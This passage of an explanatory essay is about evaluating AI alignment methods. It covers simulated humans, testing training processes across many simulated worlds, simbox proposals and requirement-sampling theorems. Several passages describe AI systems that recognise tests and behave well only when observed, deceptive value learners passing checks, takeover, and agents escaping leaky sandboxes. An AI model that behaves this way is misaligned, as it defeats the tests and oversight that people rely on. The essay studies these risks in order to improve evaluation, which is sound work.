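The ranking of methods is the result most likely to hold for real people, provided the gap is wide and the methods don't differ in the thing the simulated human gets wrong. Checking a wide gap with real people also takes few participants. If 60 percent of people prefer one method to another, a majority of 100 randomly chosen people will pick it about 97 percent of the time. If only 52 percent prefer it, reaching the same probability takes about 2,400 people. Researchers will be most tempted to rely on simulation when the gap is this narrow, but a small bias in the simulated human is then enough to reverse the result.

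Absolute scores are much less reliable. A method that reaches 96 percent of the possible reward with an oracle may reach 61 percent with people, and part of that difference may reflect what people want rather than how well the method learned it. Failure in simulation isn't conclusive either, because a method that learns little from an oracle that only counts points might do well with people who reward partial progress, as in Enduro.

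Simulated users like those in *PRISM-X* are useful for testing whether a method recovers the preferences written into them, but they can't establish whether it has learned what a particular person wants, because those preferences are a poor guide to the real person's. This matters most for research on personalisation, which often relies on simulated users. Among real people, a chatbot that learned from each user's own ratings scored only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than one that learned from everyone's. The simulated users who read the real conversations ranked the two in the opposite order.

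## From simulated worlds to the real one

The building, the goods and everyone else in a simulation can differ from reality, just as the simulated humans can. Nobody can list all the differences in advance, so researchers could run a method in many different simulations and count how often it fails, rather than try to perfect one simulation.

### Testing the process instead of the model

Kalai (2025) argued in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* for doing this with AI systems in general. Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, distinguishes a trained model from the process that produces it. The process is a human-written program that turns training data into a trained model, and developers can rerun it from scratch in a different world.

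In Kalai's proposal, every simulated world has its own synthetic training data and inhabitants, and a small program that checks whether the result is a failure. The same process might produce a language model in one world and a chess player in another. This program can check for anything that happens in the simulation, such as unfair decisions, an AI that takes control, or a criminal who uses the AI to kill everyone, but like any outcome rule, it catches only the failures its author thought of.

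Simulation lets researchers follow the consequences for as long as they like, including disasters that nobody could risk in reality. Kalai also thinks simulation makes vague principles usable. For example, to test the principle that an AI shouldn't take control, whoever writes the failure rule has to decide what taking control means.

Preference learning suits this proposal well. Suppose the process is the delivery robot's whole training method, which collects comparisons, learns a reward and trains a policy. One world is an office whose customer subtracts 20 points for each broken vase. Another is a hospital whose customer cares mostly about noise, and a third is a theatre whose customer wants the vases smashed. The method starts afresh in each world. Because the experimenter wrote every customer's preferences, the failure rule can be a regret above 10 points, and nobody has to foresee how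 the robot might go wrong.

To test the method, the researcher should train a new robot in each world rather than move one trained robot between them. A robot that has correctly learned to protect the office's vases will disappoint the customer at the theatre, even if its learning method is sound. A sound method should do well in both places because it learns from each customer separately. Changing the ground truth to expose a learner that can count only parcels is a small version of the same test. If the researcher also draws the worlds at random, the results give an upper limit on how often the method fails.

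### What 300 worlds without a failure prove

Suppose the researcher draws n worlds independently from a fixed distribution, and the method fails in a share p of all the worlds in that distribution. The probability of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A method that fails in 1 percent of simulated worlds has a 4.9 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049) of completing 300 of them without a failure. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 for the failure rate p gives 0.0099, so 300 runs without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. With one failure in 300 runs, that limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

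If none of the n simulated worlds produces a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. A limit of 1 percent offers little reassurance if failure means that everyone dies, but lowering it to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 worlds, and one in a million takes about 3 million. Each world needs a complete training run, which takes little computation for a robot in a grid and a great deal for a large language model. Kalai concedes that the proposal requires a lot of resources and needs to be made more efficient.

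The 95 percent is the chance that the test catches a method that fails in 1 percent of worlds, not the chance that a method that passes is reliable. If 20 laboratories each test such a method in 300 worlds, about one of them will see no failures. A researcher who finds a failure, repairs the method and runs it again in the same 300 worlds can't apply the formula to the new result, because the repair may work only in those worlds. They would need to test the repaired method in 300 new ones.

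The worlds also have to be independent. Suppose the researcher designs ten buildings and puts 30 different customers in each. That makes 300 worlds, but if failure depends only on the building, the test contains just ten independent draws. If none of the ten produces a failure, the researcher can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 26 percent.

### Why the limit doesn't cover the real world

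The formula applies to further draws from the same distribution. Suppose one simulated world in 1,000 has a supervisor who can't see into the hall, and the method fails in exactly those worlds. Its failure rate is 0.1 percent, well below the limit, and 300 draws have a 74 percent chance of including no such supervisor. If the real supervisor can't see into the hall, the robot will still fail. If the researcher's program never generates such a supervisor, even 3 million runs without a failure would give no information about how the method handles one.

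A guarantee for real buildings needs an assumption that connects them to the simulated ones. If real buildings are also random draws, and no kind of building is more than K times as common in reality as in the simulation, the real failure rate is at most K times the simulated one. With a simulated limit of 1 percent, K = 100 gives a real limit of 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. If a kind of building exists in reality but not in the simulation, no K satisfies the assumption. EPIC's regret bound has a similar factor for single transitions.

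Kalai acknowledges the problem and says researchers have to find a distribution from which the real world is a plausible sample. He still thinks a broad range of worlds is better than one careful simulation, which gives no guarantee if it is wrong. He compares using many worlds to trying something on many people, or even many animals, to find out whether it will work for him.

Testing a method in simulated worlds is more like testing a treatment on animals than on people. People in a medical trial belong to the same species as future patients, but the simulated worlds are not a sample from a population that includes ours. A treatment that harms mice, dogs and monkeys is probably dangerous, but one that harms none of them may still harm people. Similarly, a method that fails in many simulated worlds probably has a real fault, while success in all of them is weaker evidence that it is sound.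 Failures also need checking because, as Kalai notes, a simulator can be too strict as well as too simple.

Kalai said he loosely based the idea on a 2021 paper from his time at Microsoft Research, but he didn't name it. The closest match seems to be *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues), which first appeared as a preprint in 2020. It starts from the observation that people who learn to drive in California can drive in other states, while a program that learned road signs in one state would probably do worse in another. The learner therefore gets datasets from several states, such as Florida, Wyoming and Alabama, and has to do well in states it has never seen. The theory treats the states as random draws, as Kalai's proposal does with worlds.

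Separate datasets help because they reveal which clues are local. Within one dataset, a junction's location predicts its sign very well because signs rarely move, but it doesn't help in a new state. Garg and colleagues tested the idea with a program that had to sort web pages from several universities into categories such as faculty, student and course. Some features predicted the category well at one university and badly at another. Removing them improved the predictions for universities outside the training data.

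Training a delivery robot in several buildings could help in the same way. If every vase in one building stands on a red carpet, the robot may learn to avoid red carpets, and a second building with vases on bare floors would correct that mistake. But Garg and colleagues also point out that nobody should expect a program to recognise a yield sign if it has never seen anything like one.

Their theorems are about classifiers, and Kalai's extension to whole training processes is still a sketch. He had no paper on it in April 2025, and none seems to have followed. *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial that Kalai helped to present that December, mentions simulation only in a list of possible tools for evaluating future AI.

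### Raising an AI in a simbox

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell (2022) had already proposed using simulated worlds to develop safe AI as well as to test it. A simbox is a simulation sandbox, and LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", where empowerment is roughly an agent's ability to influence its own future. Cannell's aim is AI with abilities as broad as a person's, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and with motives modelled on human empathy and altruism. Developers would first build simulated tests that capture the essence and variety of the real problem. They would then try out designs, keep those whose agents learn what others in the simulation value and help them, and improve these designs over many rounds.

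For safety, these worlds would have physics in which minds exist separately from matter and nothing can work as a computer. The agents would grow up without concepts such as "utility function" or "developer", so they would have little reason to suspect that someone was testing or modifying them.

McCluskey (2022), in *Blog post review*, found the proposal very interesting but doubted that a simbox could be realistic enough. He worried most that the realism needed to judge an agent's motives might also help the agent escape. He also doubted that developers would have enough computing power. Yet he was fairly confident that toy worlds could be rich enough to train an AGI with human-level abilities.

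In a reply, Cannell called this a contradiction, since he saw no reason for alignment to need more realism than intelligence does. He agreed that a test of alignment needs enough other agents, of sufficient quality and variety, to cooperate and compete with. McCluskey answered that he had meant only the realism needed to test alignment, and that he was unsure how much realism is needed to produce it.

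The experiments on preference learning give McCluskey's distinction some support. An agent can become very good at CoinRun by training only on levels where the coin is on the right. Those levels are rich enough to teach the skill, but they can't show whether the agent wants the coin. A test of motives needs situations in which good and bad motives lead to different behaviour. Varied inhabitants make such situations more likely, as Cannell suggests, but developers would still have to check that the situations occur.

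McCluskey also worried that the simulated world would be too small. An agent that grows up in a world of villages, with few resources in sight, might be less ambitious than it would be in ours. Cannell replied that video games already generate vast landscapes and populations of simple characters with very little computing power. Most of the computing power would go to the intelligent agents, and he argued that training would involve many of them anyway. By his estimate, one high-end graphics chip has roughly enough processing power for a mind on the scale of a human brain but far too little memory, so the efficient approach is to train many agents in parallel that share most of their parameters. McCluskey remained sceptical.

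One estimate in the discussion of the post was that an AGI would need the equivalent of 20 years of experience, which parallel copies could gather about 100 times faster, so each design would take about ten weeks. If a test like Kalai's trained a new AGI in each of 300 worlds, the runs would take 60 years one after another, or would need 300 times the hardware to run all at once. A simbox project would more likely test a few designs in a few worlds, which would put only a weak limit on the failure rate.

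It is also unclear what should count as a failure. McCluskey summarised the proposal as a way to find out whether an AGI will help others or conquer the world. Cannell objected that a well-meaning agent might do both, taking over to stop a dangerous rival, and that the real test is how it behaves afterwards. A rule that stopped the simulation at the moment of conquest would not distinguish the well-meaning agent from the dangerous one.

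McCluskey thought a key test was how the AI would handle mind uploading, the copying of human minds into computers. An AI whose goal was to look virtuous might persuade people that it was making the right choices about uploading, and they would find it hard to tell whether it was. Cannell agreed that the question was important and suggested modelling something similar in later simboxes, but admitted that this might be difficult in a world without computers. Excluding computers helps to contain the agent, but it also removes one of the situations in which its behaviour would matter most.

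A commenter on the proposal raised another gap between the simbox and reality. An AI might behave well only until it gains abilities that need more computing power than the simbox can supply. If it gains them only after release, the simbox runs will not have tested how it behaves with them.

### Learning how to learn values

Commenters on AI alignment forums have also discussed training a general skill of value learning in simulation. A program would watch many artificial users with different goals and practise working out what each one wants. The designers know each user's goals, so they can correct the program's mistakes. After training on enough kinds of user, it would use the same skill to learn people's values, and would act on those values only once it had learned them. The commenter who proposed this compared it to a robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulations with varied physical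 properties and that then worked in reality.

Another commenter objected that a program that learns the values of artificial users might not learn those of humans. The proposer could only hope that practice with a wide variety of users would be enough. He suggested checking whether the program could reproduce the neural network inside an artificial user. But he conceded that a deceptive program might pass this check, and that the check would be hard to carry out on a human.

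The comparison with the robot hand probably makes the problem look easier than it is. Engineers know which physical properties matter for a robot hand, such as friction and weight, and can choose ranges wide enough to include the real values. Nobody has a similar list of the ways people pursue their goals. Language models that play real people don't obviously fill the gap, since the models in *PRISM-X* matched people's average preferences much better than their individual ones.

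Training on artificial users can settle questions that behaviour alone can't, but only because the designers build an answer into those users. A courier who always goes round the hall may want the vases intact and be good at getting what he wants, or he may want them broken and be consistently bad at it. If 99 percent of the artificial couriers who behave this way are the competent kind, a program trained on them will assign a 99 percent probability to a real courier wanting the vases intact. That conclusion is sensible, but the figure comes from the mix of artificial couriers the designers chose.

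For a courier, most people would accept that number. For the student who misses a deadline after several late nights, the designers would have to decide how many artificial students underestimate their work and how many enjoy writing at night, which is the kind of thing a value learner is supposed to find out. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues avoided this difficulty in one of their methods by including tasks with known rewards. They didn't test whether the skill carries over to a new kind of demonstrator, as it would have to when the demonstrators are people instead of programs.

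### Sampling requirements instead of worlds

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, apply the sampling idea to a single trained model. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, extends the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which studies how many examples a learner needs to do well on new ones. Instead of describing everything people want in one goal, the developer writes many separate requirements. Each has a loss function ℓ that scores the model's behaviour, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. The model h violates the requirement if

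E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ, with situations x drawn from D.

The requirements for the delivery robot might be that it breaks a vase on at most 5 percent of its trips through halls with vases and delivers at most 10 percent of parcels late. The framework concerns whether a model that meets the requirements in training also meets new ones from the same distribution.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate the advantage with a self-driving car that imitates human drivers. The car can improve its average score by predicting ordinary steering slightly better, even while it gets much worse at avoiding rare hazards. A separate requirement for hazards reveals this, because success elsewhere can't make up for failing it. The same approach would reveal the error about rare vases that an average hides. However, exceeding a threshold doesn't improve the score under this framework, so it can't account for the fact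 that a customer might accept one broken vase for 50 extra parcels.

To measure how well success carries over, write r for the model's true average loss on a requirement. The risk R is the average of

(max{0, r − τ})²

over a set of requirements, and the misalignment gap is

G = R(all requirements) − R(training requirements).

A large gap means that the model is worse than its success in training suggests. A small gap is encouraging only if the model also does well on the training requirements.

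Theorem 1 gives a number of tests that is enough to estimate this gap. All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, and the model is fixed before the test. The tester draws N new requirements from the full distribution and makes N draws from the training requirements, then tries the model on k fresh examples for each. If

N = 8 · ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up,

the difference between the two average scores is within ε of G with probability at least 1 − δ.

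For an error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence (ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05), ln 80 is about 4.382, so N is 3,506 and k is 10. The tester needs 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 examples across both sets. The large N averages out the differences between requirements, while k limits the bias from judging each one on a few examples.

An error of 0.1 can hide large violations, because the risk squares each one. A robot that breaks a vase on 35 percent of its trips, when the limit is 5 percent, exceeds the limit by 0.3, which adds only 0.3² = 0.09 to the risk before averaging. If it exceeds every new requirement by that much and meets all those in its training, the gap is 0.09, and an estimate of zero would still be within the allowed error. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 350,563 fresh requirements and about 70 million examples.

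Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe an estimator that checks many requirements roughly and only a few in depth, so the number of examples it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. They prove that no estimator can improve on this rate in general.

Theorem 4 is closer to Kalai's proposal, because the model has to pass every requirement in the sample. To be 95 percent confident that the model exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on at most 1 percent of requirements, the tester needs 600 requirements with 35 examples each. That is twice the 300 worlds needed for the same limit when every failure is visible, because 35 examples may reveal such a violation only about half the time.

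The whole test needs 21,000 examples and no retraining, so it takes far less compute than training a new model in each of 300 worlds. But its results apply only to the model tested. If the developer changes the model in response to the results, the new version must be tested on a new sample of requirements. A success is also weak evidence of what the same method would produce for another customer.

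These theorems assume that the developer can draw requirements from a distribution that represents what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to construct such a distribution. A developer might write 10,000 requirements about parcels, routes and opening hours, and never think of vases. The robot could pass any number of these requirements and still break every vase in the hall. An AI system could help write requirements, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that it might miss the same things as the model under test, much as a gold model can share the errors of the reward models it is used to evaluate. They also leave open how many requirements a model must train on before its success carries over to new ones.

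### Recognised tests and leaky sandboxes

A capable AI system may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Language models learn from text that describes many tests, whereas a small delivery robot has no concept of one. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists "evaluation gaming" among the behaviours that the most advanced models already show. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models take fewer covert actions when they are aware of being evaluated, and recommends testing each model in matched observed and unobserved conditions. Adding more simulated worlds wouldn't solve this. If a model can tell that all 300 are simulations and behaves well in each, the tests will find no failures, however it would behave in the real world. Cannell's agents are supposed to know too little to suspect anything,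 but McCluskey expected some of them to notice when developers changed their behaviour, and thought their conclusions would be hard to predict.

A sandbox may also leak. A simulated robot in a grid can only choose its next move, so any damage it does stays in the simulation. An agent whose job involves software needs a test with files, programs and perhaps a network connection. Each of these makes the test more realistic but also gives the agent another possible way out. The risk grows with the number of runs. If each run has a one in 1,000 chance of a leak, 300 runs have a 26 percent chance of at least one. A failure rule based only on the simulation's own records won't detect a leak, and will count a run as a success even if the agent does damage outside.
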